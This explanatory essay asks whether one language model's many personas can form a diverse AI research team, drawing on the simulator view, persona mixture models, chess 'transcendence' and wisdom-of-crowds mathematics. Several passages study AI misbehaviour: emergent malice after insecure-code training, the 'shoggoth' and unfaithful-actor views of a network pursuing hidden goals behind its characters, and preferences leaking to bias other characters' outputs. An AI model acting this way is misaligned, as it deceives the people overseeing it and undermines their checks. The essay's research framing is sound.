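# Can one language model supply many perspectives? The simulator view and the case for internal pluralism

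## What does the claim say, and what dispute is it meant to settle?

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Its developers train it on the writing of very many people, so it can write like many of them, such as a tax lawyer, a teenager on a forum or a Victorian novelist. Researchers use the word "character" or "persona" for a speaker or author in the model's output, each with its own traits, aims and beliefs. Internal pluralism is the claim that one model contains enough distinct characters to supply the perspectives of a varied team. The claim matters to a dispute about how fast AI research will go once AI systems do most of it, because those systems would be copies of one model, or of very few.

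If a laboratory runs 1,000 copies of its best model on a research problem, its director might count them as 1,000 researchers. A sceptic would reply that they amount to one researcher, because the copies had the same training and so will try the same things first and overlook the same mistakes. A defender of internal pluralism would answer that the model was never a single researcher, so the laboratory can get a team by asking one copy to work as a statistician, another as a physicist who distrusts statistics, and so on.

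A small version of this case already exists. *Automated alignment researchers* (2026), from the AI company Anthropic, describes nine copies of its model Claude Opus 4.6 working on one problem in AI safety. Each copy had its own workspace, a forum shared with the others, and a server that scored its ideas. Anthropic gave each one a slightly different and deliberately vague prompt so that they would not all pursue near-identical ideas. Without those different starting directions, all the copies quickly converged, according to The Decoder's news report on the study, *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task*. Both sides can cite this result, because the sceptic predicts the convergence and a small change of prompt did a good deal to prevent it. A study of nine copies doesn't show how many useful starting directions one model can follow before they begin to repeat, or whether the number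 could reach 1,000.

### The argument from homogeneous copies

The sceptic disputes estimates of how many researchers AI could supply. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) defines an intelligence explosion as an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of AI progress into months or less. AI systems do research that yields better systems, which then form a larger and abler workforce for the next round. Chan and colleagues estimate that once AI matches expert researchers at today's running costs, a single leading developer's computing hardware could sustain the equivalent of at least millions of top human researchers. The leading companies now employ thousands. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* likewise predicts that automated researchers will outnumber the leading human ones by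 orders of magnitude, and concludes that progress would be much faster. In Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself*, Tom Davidson of Forethought compares the jump to going from a single family doing all AI research to a city the size of New York doing it.

Against this the sceptic argues in four steps.

1. Groups whose members differ solve hard problems better than uniform groups do.
2. Copies of one model do not differ, or differ very little.
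3. So an extra copy adds less to the group than an extra person would.
4. So an intelligence explosion would go more slowly than a headcount suggests.

For step 1, the philosophers Singer and Garzino Demo (2026), in *The Future of AI is Many, Not One*, draw on the history of the peptic ulcer. For decades two hypotheses competed, stomach acid and bacterial infection, until an influential study in the 1950s seemed to rule bacteria out. Most of the field moved on. A few dissenters did not, and they turned out to be right. A thousand copies of a researcher who believed the study would have dropped the bacterial hypothesis a thousand times. (When and why differences among members help is a contested matter in its own right.)

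Phil Trammell, an economist at the research institute Epoch AI, illustrates step 2 in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026). He argues that even if every instance of a model were as clever as Einstein, their biases would be highly correlated, and that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. Some measurements support this worry. *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026) compared ways of getting product ideas from OpenAI's model GPT-4o. Diversity fell sharply when each idea came from a separate session, which is close to the laboratory's situation. Changing the model may not help much either, because KQED's *The AI ‘Hivemind’* reports a study in which more than 70 models gave similar answers to brainstorming and creative-writing prompts.

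A simple calculation shows why step 3 matters. Suppose a problem has one good approach and each researcher has a 1% chance of trying it. If 1,000 researchers choose independently, the chance that at least one tries it is 1 − 0.99^1000, or about 99.996%. If they all make the same choice, the chance is still 1%. Real groups, including human ones, fall somewhere in between. *Artificial intelligences and human scientists exhibit complementary strengths in theory building* (2026) found that human researchers' predictions were more varied than those of language models and gained more from aggregation. One explanation it offers is that the models have large, overlapping bodies of knowledge, so adding a model contributes less independent information than adding a scientist. The models in that study were different from one another, so copies of a single model should do even worse.

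Step 4 doesn't specify how much "more slowly" means. Chan and colleagues themselves list duplicated effort among the frictions that could hold back an explosion. The forum post *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* imagines a company with 200,000 AI researchers, each as good as the best humans and working 50 times faster, and guesses at a speed-up of about 20 times. It concedes that such a workforce could match any individual human and still do worse than a human group because it lacks cognitive diversity, but then assumes that somebody has solved this problem. Internal pluralism, if true, would largely justify that assumption.

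The sceptic's conclusion is comparative, so evidence that copies do good research does not refute it. In Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*, Claude closed between 26% and 96% of the "safety gap" on ten kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception and flattery of the user. Twenty-eight experienced researchers had up to eight hours to devise methods for the same benchmarks and did worse than the best automated methods. Anthropic also found that starting the automated researchers from human ideas brought no improvement. These results challenge the view that human variety is indispensable, but Anthropic does not consider them much of a direct comparison. The humans could not revise their submissions, whereas Claude made more than 150 attempts on the deception problem alone. Repeated attempts can probably substitute for variety when a benchmark scores each one, but they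 are less likely to do so on a problem that nobody yet knows how to score.

*The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) makes a related but separate argument. It holds that insights come one after another, so extra instances do not help with the novel part of research and only faster thinking does. If so, even 1,000 quite different humans would not help, and neither would internal pluralism. Trammell also gives most weight to limits of this kind, such as experiments whose later stages must wait for the earlier ones.

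### How developers make a model, and how it writes

The reply to the sceptic depends on some facts about training, which Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) explain plainly in *The Persona Selection Model*. A model consists mainly of a very large set of numbers, called its weights. Copies of a model are running instances of the same weights.

In pre-training, developers give the model the openings of an enormous number of documents, such as books, news articles, pieces of code and quarrels on web forums, and adjust its weights so that it predicts the continuations better. The model at the end of this stage, before any further training, is called the base model. It has no fixed speaker, so it can continue a speech by Barack Obama or a quarrel between forum users. Marks and colleagues argue that to continue the quarrel, it has to model what the participants want and believe.

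Changing the prompt, the text a user gives a language model to continue, can change who seems to be answering. The blog Astral Codex Ten describes a user who asked an early model a question and got a stupid answer, then asked how a super-smart AI would answer the same question and got a smart one. The story comes from Janus, a pseudonymous writer whose 2022 essay *Simulators* gave the simulator view its name. On this view, a language model is a general engine for continuing text, the agents in the text are characters it produces, and the first answer was poor because the model was continuing a text in which no clever character was speaking.

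Models write by sampling. At each step the model assigns a probability to every possible next word or fragment of a word. The software draws one at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. A setting called temperature (T) controls how often the software picks less likely candidates. It raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to one. If three candidates have probabilities of 70%, 20% and 10%, a temperature of 2 makes these about 52%, 28% and 20%, and a temperature of 0.5 makes them about 91%, 7% and 2%.

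So 1,000 copies with the same prompt will normally write 1,000 different texts. The sceptic's step 2 can be true only if it means that the copies all draw from the same probabilities, not that they write the same text. Sharing the same probabilities is still a serious limitation. If the model gives the right approach a chance of one in a hundred, 1,000 draws will almost certainly include it. If the chance is one in a billion, 1,000 draws have about a one-in-a-million chance of including it, and the laboratory would do better to find one person who finds the approach obvious. The defender of internal pluralism is interested in prompts because they change the probabilities.

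In the last stage, post-training, developers train the base model further, with examples, human preferences or rewards, until it behaves as an assistant or as a reasoning model. For an assistant, they use dialogues between a user and an "Assistant" and adjust the weights to make helpful and accurate answers more likely and harmful ones less likely. The assistant persona is the default character that results. Nearly everyone who uses a language model is talking to this character, and the laboratory's 1,000 copies would start out as 1,000 instances of it.

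### The reply in four premises

The case for internal pluralism then runs as follows.

1. In pre-training, the model learned to imitate many authors.
2. It can still produce them on request.
3. They differ in ways that matter for solving problems.
4. A team can combine their contributions without averaging them away.

Conclusion: one model can supply a team's worth of perspectives.

Few people dispute premise 1, at least for base models. The concentration objection to premise 2 is that post-training gathers the model's behaviour around a single persona. Astral Codex Ten makes the strong version of this claim, that after post-training the model only ever simulates one character, the helpful assistant. Marks and colleagues hold a milder view, that post-training selects and refines one persona from a larger space but contextual cues can still bring out the others. If Astral Codex Ten is right,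 a model asked to be a sceptical physicist simulates the assistant playing a physicist.

The shared-knowledge objection is to premise 3. All the characters draw on the same weights, so what is missing from the weights is missing from every character. Marks and colleagues, making a different point, describe a story character who says that water boils at 50°C, possibly because the author believes it. An author with that belief could not correct the error by adding a chemist to the story. Singer and Garzino Demo apply the same reasoning to a model told to criticise its own work. If its training data have a gap about some chemical interaction, its internal critics will generally share the gap.

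The same two philosophers also give the best short reply. Suppose that one copy analyses a social crisis as a neoclassical economist and another as a comparative political theorist. The economist will attend to incentives and market equilibrium, the theorist to power and historical precedent, and each may build on what the other noticed. They think such a team gains real benefits of diversity from one underlying model. The two points are consistent because a change of role can redirect attention among things the model has already learned, but it cannot add a fact that the model lacks. How far premise 3 holds therefore depends on the problem, and in particular on whether the solvers are stuck because they lack a fact or are looking in the wrong place.

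Premise 4 deserves more attention than it gets. A team that voted on the cause of ulcers in 1960 would have chosen acid, and a team that compromised would have put part of the blame on each proposed cause. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) recommends that an AI system facing incompatible answers find out why they disagree and choose an experiment that can tell them apart. That is sound advice, but it requires a procedure outside the characters, and if the default assistant runs that procedure, it may favour the answer it would have given anyway.

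The conclusion is also a matter of degree. If a model can supply twelve useful perspectives, a laboratory with 1,000 copies has about 83 copies for each perspective. That is much better than having 1,000 copies with the same perspective, but still far less varied than 1,000 different people.

There are other ways to make copies of a model less uniform, and their success would not be evidence for internal pluralism. Trammell grants that today's AI teams are much less diverse than human ones but expects further training of individual instances to make them more diverse eventually. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* proposes combining different training data, architectures and learning methods. Copies might also become different by working for a long time on different material. In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) expect a society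 of such agents that fork and specialise over time. Internal pluralism is meant to produce variety with fewer resources than any of these, since it needs only the weights that a laboratory already has and a change of prompt.

### Voices, opinions and methods

Discussions of the subject often conflate the claims that a model has many voices, that it has many opinions, and that it has many ways of solving a problem. Suppose a laboratory asks its model why a training run keeps crashing. If the model writes first as a pirate and then as a professor, it may give the same diagnosis in two voices. A cautious manager advises stopping the run and an impatient founder advises continuing it, so they differ in opinion on the same evidence. An engineer removes batches of data one at a time until the crashes stop, while a mathematician works out which quantity is growing without limit. These two differ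 in method, and either may succeed where the other fails.

Evidence for one of these claims is weak evidence for the next. A model can change its style without changing the opinions it expresses, and characters with opposite opinions may have reached them by the same reasoning. Conversely, the engineer and the mathematician may have agreed completely about the cause of the crashes, but the laboratory was still better off with both because they reasoned differently.

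The distinction affects how to read the experiments. *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* found that varied personas, together with constraints on what the product had to do, made GPT-4o's ideas significantly more diverse, though people working without AI still produced the most diverse ideas. Software turned each idea into a list of numbers representing its meaning, and the study scored diversity as one minus the average cosine similarity between pairs of lists, a measure of how closely they point in the same direction. A high score means the ideas are far apart in meaning, but doesn't establish that different ways of thinking produced them or that any of them is good. *Exploring Design of Multi-Agent LLM Dialogues for Research Ideation* (2025) also got more diverse research ideas from more varied personas. It assessed quality too, but the only judge was another language model,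 GPT-4.

Results like these support premise 2 and bear only indirectly on premise 3. Direct evidence would be a problem that the model fails under its default prompt, however many times one samples, but solves when it writes as someone else.

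## How can one network produce many characters?

Suppose a document begins, "The best evidence that rutabagas are sentient is that". Almost nobody believes this, so a good continuation depends on what else the writer probably believes, and facts about vegetables are little help. *Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) uses this example to explain why a network that learns only to predict text will tend to learn about the people who write it. A writer's beliefs and aims shape the whole document, so a network that can infer them from the first paragraph will predict the second better.

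Andreas also gives examples from a version of OpenAI's GPT-3. In one prompt, Pat watches someone drop a bowling ball and a leaf in a vacuum chamber. When the prompt introduced Pat as a physicist, the model wrote that Pat expected them to fall at the same rate. When the prompt introduced Pat as someone who had never seen the demonstration, the model wrote that Pat expected the ball to land first, and then explained why Pat was wrong. The model could produce the correct physics in both cases, but it still gave Pat a layman's mistake. The same model could also lose track of a character. In another sample, the narrator says they never ate grilled cheese before their mother died, then two sentences later says she always made it when they were a child.

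To study the mechanism in isolation, Andreas built a toy encyclopedia in which each article had one of three types of author. A-type authors believed one set of propositions, B-type authors believed a different set, and O-type authors believed everything in both sets, even where they contradicted each other. Andreas generated 10,000 articles of ten propositions each and trained a small neural network to predict them, without labeling the articles by author type. The network still learned to distinguish the types. Of the articles it wrote, 31% were consistent with an A-type author, 33% with a B-type author and the rest only with an O-type author. Early in an article, a simple classifier could identify the author's type from the network's internal numbers with 98% accuracy. When Andreas started the network from the average of those numbers over A-type articles, it wrote A-type propositions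 89% of the time.

Something similar happens with real text. Andreas describes an experiment by Radford and colleagues, who trained a network on 82 million Amazon reviews. One unit came to track whether the reviewer liked the product, and the researchers could make the network write praise or complaints by fixing that unit at a high or low value.

The toy encyclopedia contradicts itself, so the question of what the network believes about a disputed proposition has no good answer. Andreas concludes that beliefs belong only to the authors a network is modelling at the time. This is a small-scale version of premise 1 of internal pluralism. But the toy authors differ only in what they assert, so the experiment doesn't show that a network can learn different problem-solving methods in the same way.

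### Authors as a weighted mixture

Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, give the idea a mathematical form. For a finite list of possible authors, it is:

P(continuation | prompt) = sum over authors of P(author | prompt) × P(continuation | author, prompt)

So the probability of a continuation is an average of how likely each author would be to write it, weighted by how likely that author is to have written the prompt. Kang and colleagues use an integral instead of the sum because their definition of an "author" includes a speaker's passing state, such as emotions and goals, and there are infinitely many possible states.

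Suppose there are only two types of author. Type A writes 90% of all documents and type B writes 10%. The prompt is a technical opening that type A would write with probability 0.02 and type B with probability 0.40. Bayes' rule gives each type's new weight by multiplying its share by the probability that it would write the prompt, then rescaling the results so that they sum to one.

- Type A: 0.9 × 0.02 = 0.018
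- Type B: 0.1 × 0.40 = 0.040
- Type B's new weight: 0.040 / (0.018 + 0.040) ≈ 0.69

Type B was 20 times as likely as type A to write the prompt, which was enough to turn a small minority into a clear majority. Now suppose one continuation contains the solution to a problem, and type A would write it 1% of the time and type B 30% of the time. Its probability under the original weights is 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.30, or 3.9%. After the technical opening, it is 21%. A laboratory that wants this solution should therefore write its prompt the way type B would. But if the 1% and 30% stay fixed, no prompt can raise the probability above 30%, because that is how often type B would write the solution.

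Kang and colleagues describe generation as two steps: choose a speaker according to the weights, then write what that speaker would write. A language model instead adds one word at a time, and each word becomes further evidence about the author. If the next sentence is 20 times likelier from type B, B's weight rises from 0.69 to about 0.98. The two procedures produce the same range of texts in the same proportions. If the laboratory gave 1,000 copies of a base model this opening, about 690 would continue as type B and 310 as type A.

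The amount of detail in a prompt also matters. Kang and colleagues point out that a few demographic traits leave most of a person unspecified. Two runs from the same short description may invent incompatible details, and they regard the results as two different people who both fit the description, not as an error. A base model continuing the words of "a statistician" will therefore write as a different statistician each time. To get the same one in every run, the laboratory would have to supply much more detail, such as a long life story.

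The mixture formula proves little about any actual network, because it describes text written by many people whether or not a network has learned it. Kang and colleagues checked how well models match human conversation. If a model has learned what people say in a given context, it should give a person's next remark about the same probability as one of its own. They tested models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families on five collections of dialogue, including Reddit threads and conversations with chatbots. The base models gave human remarks nearly the same probability as their own, while the assistant versions gave human remarks much lower probability. This is good evidence that base models reproduce the overall spread of human conversation. It is weaker evidence that the spread divides into distinct characters with distinct skills, because a network could match the overall spread without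 having learned each character separately.

### How the simulator view developed

Janus's *Simulators* appeared in September 2022, shortly before ChatGPT. Astral Codex Ten explains that earlier writers on AI safety had expected a powerful AI to be either an agent with its own goal, a genie that carries out orders, or an oracle that answers questions. Janus argued that GPT models were none of these. He compared them to the laws of physics, which govern everything that happens but are not directed at any outcome. Janus called the model a simulator and its characters simulacra. On this view, a wrong answer is the fault of the simulacrum that gave it, much as a failed exam is the fault of the student and not of physics.

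The mixture formula can explain Janus's anecdote about the user who got a better answer by asking how a super-smart AI would respond. That wording was more likely to precede a clever answer than a stupid one, so it shifted weight towards authors who would give clever answers. The anecdote covers only one question, though, and the model must already have been able to produce the better answer.

Andreas's paper followed in December 2022. The next year, *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) compared a chatbot to a player in the game of 20 questions. A human player thinks of an object and sticks to it, but a model never commits to one. Many objects are consistent with its answers so far, and each new answer rules some of them out. On this account, a chatbot's character is likewise a set of possible characters "in superposition", which shrinks as the conversation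 goes on. Shanahan and his colleagues do not mean to imply that these characters are explicitly represented inside the system. If they are not, a laboratory might be unable to count its potential team members by inspecting the network, and would have to prompt it and see which characters it produced.

The blogger nostalgebraist applied the simulator view to assistants, and Astral Codex Ten credits nostalgebraist with the idea that ChatGPT simulates a single character. nostalgebraist returned to that character in *the void* (2025). According to a commenter, the post's core insight is that developers began with a highly underspecified character, and what people say about language models then partly filled it in.

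Marks and colleagues credit all of these predecessors in their 2026 account, the persona selection model. In pre-training, a model learns personas that include real people, fictional characters and AI systems. Post-training then refines one of these personas, the Assistant.

Some of the evidence comes from a strange effect of further training. If developers train a model to write insecure code in answer to ordinary programming requests, it may express a wish to harm people in conversations that have nothing to do with code. Marks and colleagues explain that a malicious character is one plausible source of insecure code nobody requested, so the training makes the model more likely to act as a malicious character, with that character's other traits. The same code does not have this broad effect if the training prompts explicitly ask for insecure code, since a harmless programmer would then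 write it too. Internal pluralism needs traits to occur together like this, because a laboratory that asks for a sceptic wants a whole way of thinking rather than the usual answer with some doubts added. But the experiments concern traits such as malice, so they leave open whether a character also brings skills with it.

### Is anyone behind the characters?

Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of an assistant's behaviour the personas explain. They set out a range of views on whether anything besides the personas has aims.

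On the operating system view, the network runs the characters as a simulation engine would, and any goals in the output are the characters' own. This view is the most favourable to internal pluralism. A sceptical physicist and an enthusiastic economist would run on the same network and share its faults, but neither would be serving a hidden purpose.

The opposite view is named after the shoggoth, a tentacled monster of horror fiction. It holds that the network is itself an agent, with goals that may be quite alien to people, and that it plays the Assistant for its own reasons. If so, a team of characters is really one agent, and the physicist will criticise the economist's proposal only when that suits the agent playing both.

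On the router view, which lies in between, a simple mechanism selects which character to run, and its selections can have an effect that no character intends. Marks and colleagues imagine a model with two characters, Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, who knows about events up to 2020. Its developers train it to deny any knowledge of the 2024 Olympics. The model might learn to make Alice lie, or to switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up, in which case neither character ever lies. For a laboratory, this would mean that the team members are genuine but that the mechanism influences which of them take part. A request for a harsh critic might produce whichever critic had earned the best ratings in training.

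On the actor view, the network simulates a person who plays the Assistant. A faithful actor keeps personal aims out of the performance, while an unfaithful one may distort it to serve them, for example by having Hamlet call for higher pay for actors. If one faithful actor played every member of a team, the parts could still differ as widely as the actor's talent allowed. An unfaithful actor might bias all the parts the same way, and their agreement would then be very weak evidence for their conclusion.

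On the author view, the network simulates a whole story in which the Assistant is one character, and the story may develop in ways no character intends. Marks and colleagues worry about a plot in which a helpful assistant gradually becomes corrupt. A team of characters would face a more ordinary problem, because a novelist who writes a quarrel between two economists also decides who wins it. If a laboratory has a model write a debate between its characters, the result may similarly depend on how debates in books usually end.

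How much this matters depends on what the team is for. A laboratory that wants unfamiliar suggestions can test each one itself, so it doesn't matter whether a single agent came up with them all. But if the laboratory wants the team's members to catch one another's mistakes or dishonesty, having a single agent behind them all would defeat the purpose.

Marks and colleagues do not think the evidence settles the question, but some of it weakens the most extreme views. When they gave Claude Opus 4.6 a request for a poem about cats without the usual chat formatting, it continued the request as if it were a line in a data file, much as a base model would, instead of writing a poem. They consider this evidence against strong versions of the shoggoth view, because a network with goals of its own should show some sign of them outside a chat.

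Another experiment suggests that the Assistant's preferences spread to other characters. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to continue a message in which a user flips a coin to decide between two tasks, one the Assistant likes and one it dislikes. In one version, the model assigned 88% probability to the result that led to the preferred task and 1% to the other. The base model typically assigned about 50% to each. The message was the user's, so the Assistant's preferences had affected another character's words. A defender of the operating system view can call this "persona leakage" and still deny that there is any agent behind the characters. But leakage would still be a problem for internal pluralism, because it would give every member of the team some of the same preferences.

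### When the imitation beats the authors

In the worked example, the model could do no better than the better of its two authors. According to a stronger version of the many-authors argument, a network can outperform everyone it imitates by combining what it learns from them.

*Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) demonstrated this with chess. The researchers trained networks to predict the next symbol in written records of online games, using only games by players below a certain rating. The networks received no board, no statement of the rules and no player ratings. A network trained only on games by players rated up to 1000 and another trained on players rated up to 1300 both played at a level of roughly 1500.

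The networks achieved this only at a very low temperature. At a temperature of 1, a perfectly trained network plays each move with the average of the players' probabilities, and Zhang and colleagues prove that such an average cannot beat the best player if every player counts equally in every position. Near a temperature of zero, the network almost always picks the likeliest move, which amounts to a majority vote. Suppose five players each find the best move half the time and otherwise make one particular blunder, different for each player. The average gives the best move 50% and each blunder 10%. A network that samples from this average finds the best move only half the time, as each player does, while a network that always picks the likeliest move finds it every time.

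This depends on the players making different mistakes. If all five made the same blunder 60% of the time, a network that chose the most likely move would blunder every time and do worse than any of them.

The results fit this account fairly well. Lowering the temperature raised the estimated chance of winning by about two percentage points on average, but by more than five in some positions, as one would expect if the vote mainly removed occasional blunders. A third network, trained on players rated up to 1500, did not surpass them. Zhang and colleagues suggest that its training games were not diverse enough, and they found that players' choices in common positions varied less in those games. This explanation is plausible but not firmly established, since there were only three sets of games to compare.

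The result is better evidence that a single copy can be strong than that it contains many perspectives. A majority vote makes the network a better player by discarding what is peculiar to each author, and 1,000 copies at that temperature would nearly always choose the same move. Zhang and colleagues stress that they have shown that errors can be removed, and that they have no evidence that a model can find solutions human experts could not.

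In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) extend the idea to cases where a vote would fail. They invented many facts about fictional people and places, had simulated experts write about them, and trained language models on the writing. Voting worked when the experts' errors were random. With 100 experts who each had only 20% of the facts right, the model answered more than 80% of questions correctly.

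Abreu and colleagues then gave the experts different specialities. Outsiders to a subject often share a misconception, so the majority may be wrong, but a model can still do well if people write mostly about what they know. They prove that a model that learns from two experts can outperform both only if, on average, the expert who is better on a question is also more likely to have written about it. In their experiments, each expert knew 1% or 10% of the facts, and with enough experts the model became almost perfect. It did worse when the experts wrote more about subjects outside their specialities.

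In the mixture formula, a question about patents gives more weight to patent lawyers and little to everyone else. Internal pluralism relies on the same mechanism. A persona prompt is meant to shift the weights deliberately, as the wording of a question does by default, so it should help most when the question doesn't already suggest the right kind of expert.

The hardest questions were those that no single expert could answer. For example, one expert might know where a woman was born and another might know who governs that town, but neither would know who governs her birthplace. The model in this experiment answered nearly all questions about single facts correctly, but only 34% of those that combined facts from different specialities, compared with 20% for a simple guessing rule. When it could write down the intermediate fact first, it got more than 60% right. The model had learned both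 facts but had trouble combining them without writing out the intermediate one. A conversation between two characters would put that fact in writing, but so would one character thinking aloud, so the experiment gives no particular reason to prefer a team.

These facts and experts were artificial, and real researchers only partly meet the conditions. Weak chess players blunder in many different ways, whereas most doctors made the same mistake about ulcers. Specialisation offers a better chance, because a prompt about bacteria in the stomach would have given more weight to the few doctors who still wrote about them, some of whom were right. But the laboratory would already have had to suspect bacteria to write that prompt.

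## Which differences among members make a team better?

According to premise 3 of internal pluralism, a model's characters differ in ways that matter for solving problems. Whether a difference matters depends on how the team turns its members' contributions into an answer. In a judgment task, the team has to combine its members' answers because nobody can check them yet. For example, a laboratory that asks its characters how many hours a training run will take can average their replies. In a search task, somebody can recognise the right answer once a member proposes it. If the laboratory asks why the run keeps crashing, it can test each suggested cause. A character that is valuable in a search task can be useless or harmful in a judgment task.

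### Averaging guesses

In 1906 the scientist Francis Galton collected 800 tickets from a competition to guess the weight of an ox at an English livestock show. The mean guess was 1,197 pounds, and the true weight was 1,198 (*The Wisdom of the Inner Crowd in Three Large Natural Experiments*, van Dolder and van den Assem, 2018). Some visitors guessed too high and others too low, so their errors largely cancelled out.

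The diversity prediction theorem makes this exact:

squared error of the group's mean = average squared error of the members − variance of their guesses

The variance is the average squared distance of the guesses from their mean. Suppose the true value is 10 and two members guess 8 and 14. Their mean is 11, so the group's squared error is 1. The members' squared errors are 4 and 16, which average 10. Each guess is 3 away from the mean, so the variance is 9, and 1 = 10 − 9.

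This is algebra, so it holds for any set of guesses. Since a variance can't be negative, the group's squared error is never larger than its members' average squared error. *Studying the “Wisdom of Crowds” at Scale* describes an experiment with nearly 2,000 people and 1,000 questions in which the crowd did better than its average member, averaged across questions. On squared error, at least, the crowd could not have done worse, so only the size of its advantage tells us anything about it.

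Extra variety doesn't always help. If the two members guess 2 and 20 instead of 8 and 14, the variance rises from 9 to 81, but their average squared error rises from 10 to 82 and the mean is still 11. Variety helps when the members become more different without becoming less accurate. Guesses of 8 and 14 have the same average squared error as 12 and 14, but the group's squared error is 1 instead of 9, because one guess is too low and the other too high, so their errors partly cancel. Psychologists say that such guesses "bracket" the truth.

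A laboratory could easily get bracketing from persona prompts and still gain nothing. Suppose the default assistant guesses 11, and the laboratory replaces it with an optimist who guesses 8 and a pessimist who guesses 14. Their guesses bracket the truth, and their average is more accurate than either guess, but that average is 11, which the assistant would have given with half the computation. A team of characters should therefore have to beat the default character, not just its own average member.

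### What shared errors cost

Suppose that each member's errors average zero over many questions, that all members' errors have the same variance v, and that every pair of members has the same error correlation r. The correlation is 0 if one member's error is no guide to another's, and 1 if they always err alike. The average of n such members has a variance of v(1 + (n − 1)r)/n, while the average of m fully independent members has a variance of v/m. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent members who would do as well as the actual team:

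effective team size = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

| Error correlation | 10 members | 1,000 members | 1,000,000 members |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 0.01 | 9.2 | 91 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

The effective size never exceeds 1/r, however many members join. This limit quantifies the sceptic's claim that an extra copy adds less than an extra person would. If a laboratory's 1,000 copies have an error correlation of 0.5, they are worth about two independent members, and another 999,000 copies would add almost nothing. If persona prompts lowered the correlation to 0.1 without making the members less accurate, the same 1,000 copies would be worth about ten.

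The formula can overstate the team's accuracy because it assumes that the members' errors average out to zero. If every member guesses 20% too high on every question, the average will also be 20% too high, whatever the correlation between the rest of their errors.

### A second guess from the same person

Copies of one model are more like one person answering the same question repeatedly than like a crowd of strangers. Psychologists have studied how much accuracy people gain by averaging their own guesses, an effect they call the wisdom of the inner crowd.

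Herzog and Hertwig (2009), in *The Wisdom of Many in One Mind*, asked 101 students at the University of Basel to date 40 historical events, such as the discovery of electricity. Their first guesses were typically off by about 130 years. Then 51 of the students guessed again. The other 50 had to assume that their first guess was wrong, think of reasons why, decide whether it had been too high or too low, and make a second guess from that new perspective.

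Averaging the two guesses improved accuracy by 0.3 percentage points for students who simply guessed again and by 4.1 points for those who argued against themselves. Averaging a student's first guess with another student's would have improved it by 7.1 points. The bracketing rates followed the same order, at about 8%, 14% and 18%. So a student's second guess helped a little more than half as much as another student's guess, provided the student had a reason to think differently.

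Arguing against oneself resembles following a persona prompt, because the person draws on the same memory but starts from different assumptions. Herzog and Hertwig also ran a study even closer to persona prompting, in which people forecast the 2007 Swiss parliamentary election once from their own perspective and once from that of someone unlike them. Averaging the two forecasts brought similar gains.

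*Quantifying Accuracy Improvement*, a critique of the dating experiment, disputes that the special instructions helped. Herzog and Hertwig took each student's median gain over the 40 questions, so a student who gave the same date twice on most questions would score zero, even if the few changed answers had improved a great deal. The critique found that the advantage of the instructions disappeared under measures that did not depend on how often people repeated their answers. It proposes that people may have some sense of when they can't improve on their first answer, and leave it alone unless told to change it. Researchers could easily make the same mistake with language models. Before crediting its characters with an improvement, a laboratory should check that sampling the default assistant several times doesn't achieve the same thing.

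Van Dolder and van den Assem had far more data, from contests that a Dutch casino chain held in 2013, 2014 and 2015. Visitors guessed the number of objects in a transparent container, and those who came closest shared €100,000. Many people entered repeatedly, and the three contests produced almost 1.2 million guesses. Van Dolder and van den Assem analysed the logarithms of the guesses because people tend to misjudge large numbers by a multiple rather than by a fixed amount.

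Ten guesses from one person did as well as the average of guesses from 1.6 to 2.0 different people, depending on the contest and sample. An unlimited number of guesses from one person would have matched 1.6 to 2.1 people. Some of this benefit came from people getting better with practice. Without that improvement, the limit was about 1.5 people.

In their explanation, each error has three parts: a bias that the whole population shares, a bias peculiar to the person, and noise that changes from one guess to the next. Averaging one person's guesses removes only the noise, while averaging different people's guesses also removes the personal biases. The personal biases had about twice the variance of the noise, so the errors in two guesses from one person had a correlation of about 2/3, leaving the shared bias aside. Putting 2/3 into the formula for effective team size gives 1.36 for five guesses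 and 1.43 for ten. After removing the effect of practice, van Dolder and van den Assem found 1.34 to 1.41 for five and 1.43 to 1.49 for ten, so the formula works well here.

Waiting between guesses helped, an idea that Herzog and Hertwig credit to an experiment by Vul and Pashler (2008). In that experiment, people gained more from averaging two guesses if they made them further apart in time, and Vul and Pashler argued that the delay made the guesses more independent. A later replication did not find the effect, but it did appear in the casino data. The correlation between a person's two guesses was above 0.8 when they were entered at the same moment and about 0.5 when they were entered several weeks apart. Even so, van Dolder and van den Assem estimate that averaging one person's guesses would help slightly less than averaging two people's, however long the person waited. They expect the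 inner crowd to do worse in many other settings, because everyone in the casinos saw the same container, whereas people usually also differ in what they know.

A large and varied crowd did not guarantee a good answer either. More than 160,000 people took part in 2015, but the geometric mean of their guesses was 86% too high and was more accurate than only about half of the individual guesses. The participants shared a bias that averaging could not remove.

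Sampling one model again is like asking one visitor for another guess, since it changes the noise and leaves the model's bias in place. Internal pluralism requires a persona prompt to change the bias too. The experiments on people don't rule this out, because no student in Basel had learned to imitate millions of authors. But they do suggest a way to test it, which is to compare the error correlation between two characters with the correlation between two answers from the same character. If the two are nearly equal, the characters are mostly noise. (Researchers have measured error correlations between separate models, which give a useful comparison.)

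### When one success is enough

A low error correlation also helps in a search, but for a different reason. The laboratory can test each proposal and discard the failures, so errors don't need to cancel out. One success is enough, as with the 1,000 researchers looking for one good approach. If twenty members each have a 10% chance of proposing a fix that works, at least one will succeed about 88% of the time if their attempts are independent, but only 10% of the time if they are identical.

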